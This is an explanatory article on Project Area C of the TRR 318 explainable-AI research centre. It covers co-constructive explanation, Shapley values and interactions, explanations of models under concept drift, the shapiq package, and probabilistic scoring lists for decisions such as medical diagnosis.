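# Representing and computing explanations: Project Area C of the research centre TRR 318 "Constructing Explainability"

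## The research centre, its Project Area C and the ideas the projects share

TRR 318 "Constructing Explainability" is a research centre at the universities of Paderborn and Bielefeld in north-western Germany. Its members work on explainable AI (XAI), the field that develops methods for making an AI system's output or behaviour understandable to people. The German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main public funder of academic research, has financed the centre since July 2021. TRR is short for Transregio, the DFG's name for a collaborative research centre run by more than one university.

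The first funding period lasted until December 2025 and covered 20 projects and 34 doctoral positions, according to TRR 318's brochure *Constructing Explainability* (2025). The second runs from January 2026 to June 2029. The DFG approved about 14 million euros for it, as Paderborn University announced in November 2025 in *Major success for Paderborn and Bielefeld research into social artificial intelligence*. About 75 researchers from seven disciplines now take part, according to TRR 318's *Developing Explanations Together*. They work in three project areas. Area A covers the process of explaining between two parties, Area B covers explanation as a social practice, for example inside a police department, and Area C covers how to represent and compute explanations.

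### Explanation as a two-way process

The centre grew out of an objection to the way XAI usually works. A typical method takes a trained model and one of its predictions and returns a chart or a list of reasons for the user to read. Katharina Rohlfing, a psycholinguist and the centre's spokesperson, calls this a "one-way street" in the brochure. *Explanation as a Social Practice* (Rohlfing, Cimiano et al., 2020) set out the full argument before the centre's funding began, and all twenty authors went on to lead projects there.

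They find three faults in existing work. XAI researchers tend to count an explanation as complete once it accurately describes the inside of a system, regardless of who receives it. Researchers who consider the recipient mostly personalise the explanation by recording the person's role, level of expertise or preferences and fitting it to that profile, although what a person understands changes during a conversation. These researchers also assume that a fixed, identifiable gap in the person's knowledge exists before the conversation starts. In everyday life, people often discover what they don't understand only while someone is explaining it to them.

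Heike Buhl, a psychologist at the centre, uses the example of a light switch in the brochure to distinguish two kinds of understanding. If a guest asks how to turn on the light and the host tells them to press the switch, the guest can now act, which the centre's researchers call enabledness. If the guest then asks how that works, the host may explain that the switch moves a lever, which closes a connection and lets electricity flow. The guest now also has some comprehension of the wiring.

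In this exchange the host is the explainer and the guest is the explainee. The explanandum, the thing that needs explaining, was at first how to operate the lamp. With the second question, the guest changed it to how the switch works. If the guest frowns at the word "connection" and the host notices, the host is monitoring, which means tracking what the partner has understood. The guest monitors too, by judging whether the host is giving too much detail or too little. If the host then uses a simpler comparison, the host is scaffolding, which means adjusting the help to what the partner can manage at that moment. The term comes from research on adults who help children with a task just beyond their abilities and withdraw the help as the children improve. Co-construction is the whole exchange, in which explainer and explainee work out together what to explain and how.

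Rohlfing and colleagues also give the idea a formal outline. Write $C_{EE}[t]$ for the explainee's understanding at time $t$. The explainer has no direct access to it and must infer a model of it, $M_{ER}(C_{EE}[t])$, from questions, nods and puzzled looks. The explainer also has a goal, $G_{ER}[t]$, for what the explainee should come to understand, and this goal may shift during the conversation. Monitoring then means estimating the difference

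$$\Delta\bigl(G_{ER}[t],\, M_{ER}(C_{EE}[t])\bigr),$$

and scaffolding means doing something to reduce it. This is more a research plan than a method. How a machine should infer $M_{ER}$ from a person's signals, and how it should compute the difference, appear in the paper as open questions.

Most of the support for the thesis comes from conversations between people. The 2020 paper cites an experiment by Clark and Krych in which pairs who could not monitor each other made eight times as many errors as pairs who could. This result comes from research on joint tasks in general, and according to the paper, such findings still had to be tested for explanations.

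The centre's own field studies, as TRR 318 summarises them, had more mixed results. At a children's hospital, its linguists found that doctors' monologues dominated the explanations and that patients or their caregivers started most stretches of dialogue. So explainees do shape an explanation, though they often have to take the initiative. In another project, lay users kept digital diaries of their dealings with AI. Most made sense of the systems by themselves, as far as their purpose required, and often didn't need a formal explanation. Together, these results seem to favour systems that respond to what a user wants to know over systems that explain at every opportunity, but they don't yet show that a machine can respond in this way.

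### ChatGPT and the second funding period

The centre was in its second year when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In the brochure, Philipp Cimiano, a computer scientist and the centre's deputy spokesperson, describes the release as a huge challenge that changed much of the research on technology and opened new possibilities to every user. The members formed a working group on generative AI, which began to build a prototype of a large language model (a system that learns from large amounts of text to produce text) for explanatory dialogue. New research projects followed.

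A chatbot can take follow-up questions, so its explanations are not simply one-way. Cimiano argues, however, that language models are interactive but not co-constructive, because they lack sensitivity to the context that emerges from a conversation. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence for this. The model tested, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, asked questions to check understanding, but its monitoring and scaffolding remained limited. That model dates from 2024 and current models are far stronger, so the finding is weak evidence about what people use today.

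The main subject of the second period is context, which includes the situation, the user's professional role, the task, earlier interactions, and the knowledge that two partners build up as they talk. In the Paderborn University announcement, Cimiano explains that a brief technical explanation may help in one context while another calls for a longer, everyday one, and that needs can vary even within a single setting. According to *TRR 318-2*, Paderborn University's abstract for the new period, the aim is for a system to work out the relevant context with the user during the interaction, instead of receiving it as a fixed list of facts beforehand. The centre calls the general approach social XAI, and *Social Explainable AI* (Rohlfing, Främling and colleagues, 2026) treats it at book length.

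At the kick-off event in March 2026, TRR 318 presented two new projects on language models. Researchers in B07 study how people ask systems such as ChatGPT for explanations and how they learn to judge the answers. C07 is one of the computational projects.

### The projects of Area C

Area C has had seven projects. DFG's *TRR 318* lists the heads of the original six, and the centre's project pages, from *Project C01* to *Project C07*, give the projects' disciplines and aims.

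| Project | Heads | Disciplines | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| C01, healthy distrust | Barbara Hammer, Ingrid Scharlau | Computer science, psychology | To find out whether explanations can support a critical attitude, so that users question an AI system's output when there is reason to |
| C02, situation-adapted decision models | Eyke Hüllermeier, Kirsten Thommes | Computer science, economics | To build understandable decision models that suit the situation and draw on the knowledge of the people who decide |
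| C03, explaining change | Barbara Hammer, Eyke Hüllermeier | Computer science | To detect how a model changes as new data arrive, and to explain the change |
| C04, metaphors | Ingrid Scharlau, Henning Wachsmuth | Psychology, computer science | To study what a metaphor highlights and what it hides when someone uses it to explain |
| C05, collaborative knowledge exploration | Philipp Cimiano, Stefan Kopp | Computer science | To develop ASCODI, a dialogue system that helps doctors compare possible diagnoses |
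| C06, speaker traits (ended 2025) | Reinhold Häb-Umbach, Petra Wagner | Computer science, linguistics | To explain what makes voices sound different |
| C07, language models that co-construct (since 2026) | Axel-Cyrille Ngonga Ngomo, Henning Wachsmuth | Computer science | To adapt language models so that they build up an explanation with the user step by step |

Four of the seven projects pair computer scientists with researchers from another discipline. In C01, for instance, a machine-learning group in Bielefeld works with a psychology group in Paderborn. The pairing affects the quality of the evidence, because an explanation can be mathematically exact without helping its reader understand, and only a study with people can reveal that. C03, C05 and C07 stay within computer science, although the C05 team cooperates with epilepsy specialists in Bochum and Bielefeld. Hammer, Hüllermeier,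 Scharlau and Wachsmuth each head two of the projects.

The older projects are also turning to language models. The DFG now lists C01 as *Explanations for healthy distrust in large language models (C01)*, and Benjamin Paaßen joined as a third head in January 2026. Its researchers will study people who write academic texts with the help of such a model. According to Paderborn University's *TRR 318-2*, C03's researchers plan to move from single models to compound systems, in which several components work together.

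C06, which ended with the first period, dealt with explaining voice qualities. These are hard to describe in words, and beginners have trouble learning what to listen for from adjectives such as "hoarse", "breathy" or "creaky" alone. The team therefore built a system that explains by example, generating speech samples in which different voices say the same thing. TRR 318's *Project C06* reports on the last experiment, in which speech therapy students received an explanation of creaky, breathy and rough voices with the system's help. Their judgements agreed more closely with an expert assessment than those of a control group. The experiment measured what students could do after the explanation, which is a better test than asking whether they liked it. It did not show how well the system would serve listeners with no training in speech, although explaining voices to general audiences was one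 of the project's aims.

The C06 researchers also had to explain how their software represents a voice. The software separates the parts of a speech signal that vary fast from those that vary slowly and stores the slow ones, which carry much of the voice's character, as a list of numbers. In *On Feature Importance and Interpretability of Speaker Representations*, Rautenberg, Kuhlmann and colleagues (2023) asked which properties of a voice this list captures and which numbers are responsible. They could predict certain acoustic properties fairly well from the list. They used Shapley values, which are also central to the work in C03, to determine how responsible each number was.

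### Feature importance and the Shapley value

A machine-learning model turns input variables, or features, into a prediction. A bank's model might use an applicant's income and debts to estimate the probability that the applicant will repay a loan. Feature importance is a number that measures how much the model relies on one feature. It can describe the whole model, for example as the accuracy lost when incomes are shuffled among applicants. It can also describe a single prediction, as the amount by which one applicant's income raised or lowered the estimated probability.

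The single prediction poses an awkward problem, because features act together. A high income may count for little while the debts are unknown and for a lot once the model has the information that they are small. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved a problem of the same form in 1953, for players in a game who earn a sum together and have to divide it. His rule gives player $i$ the amount

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\bigr].$$

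Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ players, $T$ is any group of them (a coalition) without player $i$, and $v(T)$ is what that coalition can earn by itself. The term in square brackets is the marginal contribution of $i$, the extra amount that $i$ brings by joining $T$. The fraction weights this contribution by the probability that exactly the members of $T$ arrive before $i$ if the players arrive one by one in random order. The Shapley value is thus a player's average marginal contribution over all possible orders of arrival.

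When Shapley values are used to explain a prediction, the features are the players. $v(T)$ is the model's average prediction when the features in $T$ have this applicant's values and the remaining features vary as they do in the data. So $v(\emptyset)$, with no features known, is the average prediction over everybody, and $v(N)$, with all features known, is the prediction for this applicant. The Shapley values of all features always add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$.

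Suppose the bank's model gives 0.40 on average, 0.60 when only the applicant's income is known, 0.50 when only the debts are known, and 0.90 when both are known. Income adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.30. Debts add 0.10 if they come first and 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 if they come second, so their Shapley value is 0.20. The two values sum to 0.50, the difference between 0.40 and 0.90. Of that 0.50, 0.20 arises only because the two features occur together. Shapley values split this 0.20 evenly between the features, whereas Shapley interactions, an extension that the C03 researchers work on, show it separately.

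The result depends on how $v$ treats unknown values. Income and debt are usually correlated, and one can let the unknown debts vary over all applicants or only over those with a similar income. The two options correspond to different questions and can give different numbers for the same model and the same person. A chart of Shapley values is also a clear case of the one-way explanation the centre objects to, since it does not depend on who is reading it. Rohlfing and colleagues list Shapley values among the mostly visual techniques of existing XAI.

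The sum also takes a lot of computation, because it runs over every coalition and the number of coalitions doubles with each additional feature. With twenty features, a single prediction requires $2^{20}$, or about a million, values of $v$. If the model keeps learning from new data, the result soon describes a model that is no longer in use.

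## Explaining a model that changes

Project C03 seeks to explain how a model changes. Without such explanations, a bank that retrains its lending model every night would need a new chart of Shapley values every morning, and its staff would have to work out for themselves what had changed since the day before.

Models have to change because of concept drift, a change over time in the process that generates the data. If $P_t(x,y)$ is the probability of seeing the features $x$ together with the outcome $y$ at time $t$, then drift has occurred when $P_s(x,y) \neq P_t(x,y)$ for two times $s$ and $t$. Since $P_t(x,y) = P_t(x)\,P_t(y \mid x)$, this can happen in two ways. The bank may attract a different mix of applicants, which changes $P_t(x)$, or applicants with the same income and debts may start to repay more or less often, which changes $P_t(y \mid x)$. Researchers call the second change real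 drift, and it is likely to make an unchanged model less accurate.

A model that keeps learning can adapt to drift without a change in its accuracy. If repayment depends mainly on income before a recession and mainly on debts afterwards, the model might get 90% of cases right in January by using incomes and 90% right in June by using debts. Its accuracy would not reveal the switch. In *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2022) give an example from a stream of electricity-price data, where the importance of the features shifted while the model's performance stayed level.

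### Comparing the model before and after

*Agnostic Explanation of Model Change based on Feature Importance* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2022) presents the project's first method, which compares two snapshots of a model. It uses permutation feature importance, the rise in a model's error when one feature's values are shuffled among the observations. An existing drift detector, ADWIN, monitors the model's accuracy. When the accuracy changes significantly, the method collects the next $K$ observations and measures how far the new model's outputs differ from the old model's on the same inputs. If the difference exceeds an adjustable threshold, the method shows the user how much each feature's importance has risen or fallen.

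One test used artificial objects with three sizes, three colours and three shapes. At first the model had to pick out objects that were small and red, and after 1,250 observations it had to pick out those that were medium or large. For one of the models, the importance of size and colour averaged about 0.15 each over 100 runs before the switch. Afterwards it was 0.44 for size and zero for colour. These numbers agree with values calculated by hand (4/27 each for size and colour before, 4/9 for size after), so the method recovered the change correctly in this test.

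The explanation comes late, however, because the user has to wait for ADWIN to react and then for another $K$ observations (300 in this test and 1,000 in a harder one). A more serious problem is that the procedure relies on a change in accuracy to start. Muschalik and colleagues argued that a model most likely changes when its performance does, but in a case like the electricity stream the procedure might never start.

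### Incremental permutation feature importance

iPFI avoids both problems by updating the importance of every feature with every new observation. When an observation $(x_t, y_t)$ arrives, the current model $h_t$ first makes its prediction, and the algorithm records the error. It then picks an earlier observation, copies that observation's value of feature $j$ into $x_t$, and lets the model predict again. Write $\tilde{x}_t$ for the altered input. The rise in error is

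$$\lambda_t = \lVert h_t(\tilde{x}_t) - y_t \rVert - \lVert h_t(x_t) - y_t \rVert .$$

A single $\lambda_t$ is very noisy, because the borrowed value may happen to be almost the same as the original. The algorithm therefore blends it into a running average,

$$\phi_t = (1-\alpha)\,\phi_{t-1} + \alpha\,\lambda_t ,$$

and only then does the model learn from the new observation.

The parameter $\alpha$ sets how quickly older observations lose weight in the average. A window of $N$ observations corresponds roughly to $\alpha = 2/(N+1)$, so a window of 99 gives $\alpha = 0.02$. If a feature's importance is 0.10 and the new $\lambda$ is 0.40, the updated value is only $0.98 \times 0.10 + 0.02 \times 0.40 = 0.106$. If the model has come to rely on the feature more, and $\lambda$ stays around 0.40, half the gap closes in about 35 observations. Fumagalli and colleagues found values of $\alpha$ between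 0.001 and 0.01 reasonable in their experiments. At those two values, half the gap takes about 690 and 70 observations to close, respectively. iPFI therefore has a delay too, but the user sees the importance start to change with the first observation.

It also matters which earlier observation supplies the value. Under uniform sampling, every past observation is equally likely to be drawn. Under geometric sampling, the algorithm keeps a reservoir of $L$ observations and replaces a random old one with each new one, so the chance of drawing an observation falls by a constant factor with every step of its age. Geometric sampling is safer when the features themselves drift, because uniform sampling would test today's model with, for example, incomes from before a period of high inflation.

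Fumagalli and colleagues proved how close the expected estimate comes to the true importance. For a model that stays fixed, each observation multiplies the bias by $1-\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.02$, less than 2% of the bias is left after 200 observations. The variance is of order $-\alpha\log\alpha$ under uniform sampling and of order $\alpha + 1/L$ under geometric sampling, so a smaller $\alpha$ gives a steadier estimate that reacts more slowly. If the model changes, the bias can be as large as the differences between the current model's outputs and those of its earlier versions. The proofs also assume that observations come independently from one distribution. The guarantees are therefore weakest just after a large drift, when a user most needs the explanation, so the evidence for that situation has to come from experiments.

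The main experiment used the Agrawal stream, an artificial series of loan applications. After 10,000 observations, the researchers changed the rule for granting a loan from one based on salary and age to one based on education and age. In a second version, they kept the rule but swapped the values of the two important features with those of two unimportant ones. iPFI reflected both changes immediately and stayed close to the values from ordinary permutation importance, which the researchers recomputed at fixed intervals as a reference. On elec2, a real stream of about 45,000 electricity-price records, they swapped the most important feature with a random one, and only geometric sampling, not uniform sampling, matched the reference.

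These results are convincing for the drifts tested, but the researchers introduced all of those drifts themselves, even in the real data. They also didn't test whether watching a set of moving curves helps people understand a changing model, and they called experiments with people "paramount" for future work. In the journal version, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2023) point out that the method needs only linear time and constant memory, so computing demands are unlikely to prevent its use. But *Dynamic Features Adaptation in Networking* (2025), an outside paper on communication networks, describes the results of incremental explanation methods as promising and their adoption as "still limited".

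The group extended the approach to two other kinds of explanation. *iSAGE* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2023) presents an incremental version of SAGE, which uses the Shapley value to divide a model's overall performance among its features. *iPDP* (Muschalik and colleagues, 2023) does the same for partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes as one feature varies.

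### Shapley interactions

Permutation importance removes one feature at a time, and this can mislead when features overlap. In the Agrawal data, commission depends on salary. A model that has learned to use both may lose little when only one of them is missing, because the other makes up for it. The Shapley value helps by averaging over all groups of features, but it still gives each feature a single number, and very different situations can produce the same numbers. Here are three games with two players, each with $v(\emptyset)=0$:

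| Game | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | Shapley values | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only both together succeed | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 and 5 | 10 |
| Each contributes separately | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 and 5 | 0 |
| Either one is enough | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 and 5 | −10 |

The last column is $v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\emptyset)$, the joint effect beyond the separate effects. A positive value means that the features complement each other, and a negative one means that they duplicate each other. With more than two features, the same difference depends on which other features $T$ are already known:

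$$\Delta_{ij}(T) = v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T).$$

A Shapley interaction is a weighted average of this quantity over all coalitions $T$ of the remaining features. Analogous formulas exist for three or more features.

*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) applies this to a language model that rates how positive a text is. In the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable", the word "but" by itself lowers the rating. Its Shapley value is still positive because it has a strong positive interaction with "bad", whose meaning it softens, and another with "enjoyable".

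### From sampling to exact methods

Without knowledge of the model's internals, computing exact interactions requires its output for all $2^n$ coalitions, as computing exact Shapley values does. Every coalition has a positive weight in the averages, so changing the output for any one of them would change the result. The explanation also grows, since 30 features form 435 pairs and 4,060 triples.

C03's researchers first dealt with this by sampling. Their SHAP-IQ (2023) draws random coalitions and reuses each value $v(T)$ in the estimate of every interaction, with a suitable weight and sign. KernelSHAP-IQ (2024) extends KernelSHAP, a widely used method that fits a linear function to the sampled values and uses its coefficients as estimates of the Shapley values. KernelSHAP-IQ also fits terms for groups of features. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) write in *Proxy-Based Approximation of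 Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* that SHAP-IQ is fast but inaccurate, while KernelSHAP-IQ is accurate but needs an impractical number of samples when there are many terms to fit.

Sometimes a different choice of samples can replace the extra terms. A common technique is to sample each coalition together with its complement, the coalition of all the other features. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) proves that, with this sampling, KernelSHAP gives exactly the same Shapley values as a regression that also fits a term for every pair of features.

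Exact answers are feasible when the structure of the model is known. A decision tree sends each input along a path of yes-or-no splits to a leaf that holds the prediction. Whether a coalition leads to a given leaf depends only on the features along that path. An algorithm can therefore go through the leaves instead of the coalitions, and features that never share a path have no interaction. In a graph neural network, which processes data such as molecules, each node exchanges information only with its neighbours for a fixed number of rounds, so its final representation depends only on nearby nodes. If the model then combines these representations linearly, a group of nodes that never falls within one such neighbourhood has no interaction, and the algorithm can leave it out.

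*shapiq* (2024) introduced the group's open-source Python package, which collects these methods. According to PyPI's *shapiq* page, version 1.8.0 came out on 20 October 2026. The package computes exact explanations for tree models from the common libraries and offers a range of estimators for other models. In August 2026 a new method replaced TreeSHAP-IQ, the group's tree algorithm from 2024, as the default for one of the two ways of explaining trees. The older polynomial algorithms became numerically unstable at around 28 different features on a path, and the new one computes interactions more than 100 times as fast.

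The same release fixed an error in which a rounding difference could make the software explain a different leaf from the one the model had used, even though the formula was exact. In the XGBoost models that the developers measured, this affected about half the cases in at least one tree of the ensemble. Since May 2026, the package has also shown plain Shapley values by default, and users have to request interactions.

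### ProxySHAP

ProxySHAP, which Thies and colleagues presented in May 2026, brings the exact tree methods to models that aren't trees. It samples some coalitions and computes the real model's value $v(T)$ for each. It then trains a tree model $\hat v$, the proxy, to predict these values from a list of which features are present, and calculates the proxy's interactions exactly. Since the proxy will be somewhat wrong, a final step can estimate the interactions in what it missed. This works because interactions are additive:

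$$\phi_S(v) = \phi_S(\hat v) + \phi_S(v - \hat v).$$

The first term is exact. For the second, the residual, ProxySHAP uses the sampling estimator from SHAP-IQ.

Thies and colleagues tested ProxySHAP on 54 datasets of tables, images, text, graphs, and images paired with text. They compared it mainly with KernelSHAP-IQ, previously the most accurate method with many samples, and ProxySPEX, previously the most accurate with few. ProxySPEX also trains a tree model, but the computation it needs to extract the interactions grows exponentially with the depth of the tree, and it doesn't correct for the proxy's errors. ProxySHAP had the lowest error with both few and many samples, often by orders of magnitude. Many of the models explained were themselves trees, which may favour a tree proxy, as Thies and colleagues note, but the advantage also held for other kinds of models. All the tests involved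 explaining single predictions of finished models, so they don't show how well the method would follow a model that is still learning.

The correction can make the result worse. When interactions among up to $k$ of $n$ features are estimated from $m$ sampled coalitions, the bound on the correction's variance grows like $n^{k-1}/m$. With 100 features, going from pairs to triples raises $n^{k-1}$ from 100 to 10,000. The noise the correction adds can then easily exceed the error it removes. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features, or when $m$ is much larger than $n^{k-1}$. It has been off by default in shapiq since August 2026.

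ProxySHAP is only partly a result of TRR 318. Two of its six authors, Fumagalli and Muschalik, acknowledge the centre's second-period grant in the funding statement, which doesn't link the other four to the centre.

### What it means for a feature to be absent

The results of all these methods depend on how $v$ treats unknown features, as do the Shapley values of the bank's loan applicant. Critics object that an explanation then reflects this choice as well as the model.

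The group's experiments show that the way a feature is removed can greatly change its measured importance. *On Feature Removal for Explainability in Dynamic Environments* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2023) compares the two usual methods on data streams. Interventional removal draws the missing value from all observations, while observational removal draws it only from those that resemble the case being explained. In the Agrawal stream, people with a salary above 75,000 receive no commission, yet interventional removal may well test the model on someone who earns 140,000 plus a commission of 50,000. Interventional removal gave commission a high importance because the model used that feature, whereas observational removal gave it a low one because salary already provides much of the same information.

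A second stream had four features, but only the first determined the outcome. For the first 10,000 observations all four were perfectly correlated, and the model happened to learn from the second. Interventional removal revealed this, while observational removal gave all four similar scores. After the researchers removed the correlation, the model had to switch to the first feature, and both approaches gave consistent results. Fumagalli and colleagues conclude that the choice between the approaches should depend on the purpose. An earlier paper by Chen and others describes the interventional approach as "true to the model" and the observational one as "true to the data".

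A 2025 conference paper on functional ANOVA generalises this reply. Functional ANOVA is a statistical technique that splits a function into the effects of single features, pairs and larger groups. Fumagalli and colleagues use it to sort existing methods by how they fill in absent features: with a fixed baseline value, with values sampled independently of the known features, or with values sampled to take them into account. They prove that the last two agree whenever the features are independent. In a simulation where all features had a correlation of 0.9, the third option assigned about as much individual effect to a feature the model did not use as to the features it did use. This option can also produce an interaction term for a purely additive model, only because two inputs are correlated.

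This only partly answers the objection. A specialist can now choose deliberately, but someone reading the chart still has to know which question it answers. It also follows from the definitions that if absent features depend on the known ones, a feature's importance can change because correlations in the data have changed, even if the model has not. Interventional removal therefore seems the better default for a user who wants to know how the model has changed, despite its unrealistic test cases.

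### Explaining the drift, and systems with several parts

In Bielefeld, Fabian Hinder, Valerie Vaquet and Hammer also study how to explain what has changed in the data, rather than in the model. *Model Based Explanations of Concept Drift* (2023) describes their approach, which turns this into an ordinary explanation problem. They train a model to predict from an observation's features when the observation was made. If the model does better than chance, the data have drifted, and standard methods such as feature importance then show which features made the prediction possible. The paper also applies incremental permutation importance to water data. The European Research Council has supported this line of research through its Water-Futures grant, so it complements C03 but is not a product of TRR 318.

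In the second funding period, C03 plans to move to compound systems and change its approach. Almost all the work described so far is post hoc, meaning that researchers explain an existing model from outside. Paderborn University describes the new aim as "ex-ante" methods, which developers would design in advance. A compound system might be an assistant in which one component searches for documents, another writes an answer from them and a third checks it. When its answers change, the cause may lie in any of the three or in how they work together.

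## Simple decision models and how people rely on AI advice

The researchers in Project C02 work with decision models that need little explaining because a person can read them in full and apply them with pencil and paper. According to Paderborn University, the original plan was to let users search the possible models for one with the balance of accuracy and simplicity they needed.

### Scoring systems and scoring lists

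Doctors have long used simple models known as scoring systems. A scoring system is a short list of yes-or-no features, each worth a whole number of points. The user adds up the points for the features that are present and checks whether the total reaches a threshold. With $x_i = 1$ if feature $i$ is present and $x_i = 0$ if it is not, the decision is positive when

$$T(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} s_i x_i \ge t .$$

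This has two drawbacks. A patient who barely reaches the threshold gets the same answer as one far above it, and the user has to check every feature even if the first two have settled the matter. Hanselle, Heid and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Scoring Lists for Interpretable Machine Learning*, address both. Their probabilistic scoring list consists of features $F = (f_1, \ldots, f_K)$ in a fixed order, integer scores $S = (s_1, \ldots, s_K)$ and a map $q$. Once the user has checked the first $k$ features and reached the total $T$, $q(k,T)$ is the estimated probability of a positive case. At each stage, this probability must never fall as the total rises:

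$$T < T' \;\Rightarrow\; q(k,T) \le q(k,T').$$

Gaining points must never lower a patient's estimated risk. Otherwise a patient could gain points for a warning sign and end up with a lower estimated risk, which users would see as a contradiction. Each stage is a complete model, so the user can stop as soon as the probability is high or low enough to make a decision. A user who continues keeps the points already counted. *Learning decision catalogues for situated decision making* (Heid, Hanselle and colleagues, 2024) calls such a coherent collection of models a decision catalogue.

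An invented example shows how a list works. Suppose 30% of the patients at a clinic have a certain disease. Sign A is worth 2 points and is present in 40% of patients. Sign B is worth 1 point. The list gives these probabilities of disease:

| Stage | Total 0 | Total 1 | Total 2 | Total 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing checked | 0.30 | – | – | – |
| A checked | 0.10 | – | 0.60 | – |
| A and B checked | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

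Whether a doctor should treat a patient depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a missed case has a loss of $M$. If the patient is ill with probability $p$, the expected loss is $1-p$ with treatment and $Mp$ without it. The two are equal at $p = 1/(M+1)$. If a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, the doctor should treat when $p$ is 0.20 or higher.

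Before any check, the doctor would treat everybody, since 0.30 is above 0.20. After checking A, the doctor treats patients who have it, whose probability is 0.60, but not those without it, whose probability is 0.10. For patients with A, the doctor can stop there, because their probability stays above 0.20 whether or not they have B. Checking B changes the decision only for the 15% of all patients who have B but not A, whose probability rises from 0.10 to 0.25. The expected loss per patient falls from 0.70 to 0.40 with the first check and to about 0.36 with the second. If B were an expensive blood test, the doctor might reasonably skip it.

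### Learning a list from data

The learning algorithm builds the list one feature at a time. At each stage it tries every remaining feature with every permitted score, groups the training cases by their new totals and calculates the expected entropy

$$E = \sum_{T} \frac{N_T}{N}\, H(q_T), \qquad H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q).$$

Here $N_T$ is the number of cases with total $T$, out of $N$ cases. The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty. It is 1 when both outcomes are equally likely and 0 when the outcome is certain. The algorithm keeps the combination with the lowest $E$. In the invented example, $E$ falls from 0.88 to 0.67 with A and to 0.63 with B.

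Hanselle and colleagues compute the probabilities with isotonic regression, which finds the values that fit the data most closely without falling as the total rises, or with a smoother alternative called beta calibration. They don't use the raw share of positive cases at each total, because in small groups that share may fall by chance as the total rises. Numerical features such as age also need a cut-off, and choosing it while building the list worked better than fixing it beforehand.

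The main test used data on 1,199 patients who had seen a general practitioner about chest pain, 135 of whom had coronary heart disease. The first five features the algorithm chose were the five in the Marburg Heart Score, which doctors already use. The probabilities were about as good as those from logistic regression, a standard statistical model with unrestricted weights. When a missed case was counted as ten times as bad as a false alarm, the expected loss fell up to the fifth feature and then rose slightly. Hanselle and colleagues suggest that the restriction to small whole numbers may explain the rise, since a list cannot give a minor feature a very small weight.

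Scoring lists did worse on two smaller medical datasets, with 116 and 583 patients. Their probability estimates were less accurate than those from logistic regression and got worse as the lists grew, because a longer list divides the same patients among more totals. Hanselle and colleagues therefore also calculate a confidence interval for each probability and let a cautious user decide by its upper end. But on these two datasets, the cautious rule recommended treating every patient at every stage, so the list could not help decide whom to treat. Scoring lists seem ready for problems like the chest-pain data, with a few strong yes-or-no signs and over a thousand cases. For small datasets, Hanselle and colleagues acknowledge that they still need a safeguard against overfitting.

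### More than two options, and help from experts

Many decisions involve more than a yes or a no. Heid, Kornowicz and colleagues (2026), in *MSL*, extend the lists to several classes by giving each feature a separate score for every class. The class with the highest total is the prediction, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the totals into probabilities:

$$\hat p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{s_{c'}}}.$$

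One example model predicts a footballer's position by adding up points for each position. Forward and goalkeeper start with 0 points, and midfielder and defender with 1, because teams have more midfielders and defenders. If a player shoots often, forward and midfielder gain 2 points each, defender gains nothing and goalkeeper loses 3. The totals are 2 for forward, 3 for midfielder, 1 for defender and −3 for goalkeeper, which gives a probability of about 66% for midfielder and 24% for forward. Other features, such as passing and height, can change these probabilities.

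Heid and colleagues compared the method with others on six datasets. On the three with two classes, it was generally slightly less accurate than the original scoring lists. On the three with more classes, it was usually somewhat less accurate than logistic regression and two methods that combine many decision trees. Those three methods could build a new model at each stage, whereas a scoring list has to keep its earlier features and scores. The loss in accuracy seems acceptable where people apply the model by hand or stop early.

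Heid and colleagues also asked 31 people, recruited online, to each guess the positions of ten footballers from the players' career statistics. The participants were right 63% of the time, compared with 83% for a scoring list. This shows that people's guesses could be improved, but not that the list would improve them, because no participant used it.

The next step would be to build lists together with experts, a form of co-construction in which the explainee helps to shape the model. The researchers already did a little of this in the chest-pain test, where they used medical knowledge to code each feature so that its presence raised the risk, and the algorithm had to consider only positive scores. Heid and colleagues propose also letting an expert change the order of the features and the scores. This could correct mistakes made by an algorithm that never revises its earlier choices, and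 an expert may be more willing to use a model they helped to build. Heid and colleagues also warn that biased experts can limit the benefit. TRR 318's *Project C02* lists a 2024 workshop paper on co-constructing scoring systems, but the 2025 conference paper on multi-class lists still describes the combined approach as future work.

### Who chose the features?

People might follow a model's advice more readily if they value an expert's part in building it. *Algorithm, expert, or both?* (Kornowicz and Thommes, 2025) tested this with 216 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant judged whether each of 20 patients had cardiovascular disease and whether each of 20 football matches was a home win. They saw 12 features per case, and the advising model used six of them. About half the participants could choose whether an algorithm, an expert or both together had selected these six, while the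 others received one of the three descriptions at random. The features and the advice were actually the same for everyone, so any difference had to come from the description.

In 218 choices, participants chose the combination 48% of the time, the expert 32% and the algorithm 20%. To measure reliance, the researchers had participants decide first and showed them the advice only if it differed from their decision. In these 2,669 disagreements, participants switched to the advice 45% of the time. Neither the description nor the freedom to choose had a significant effect.

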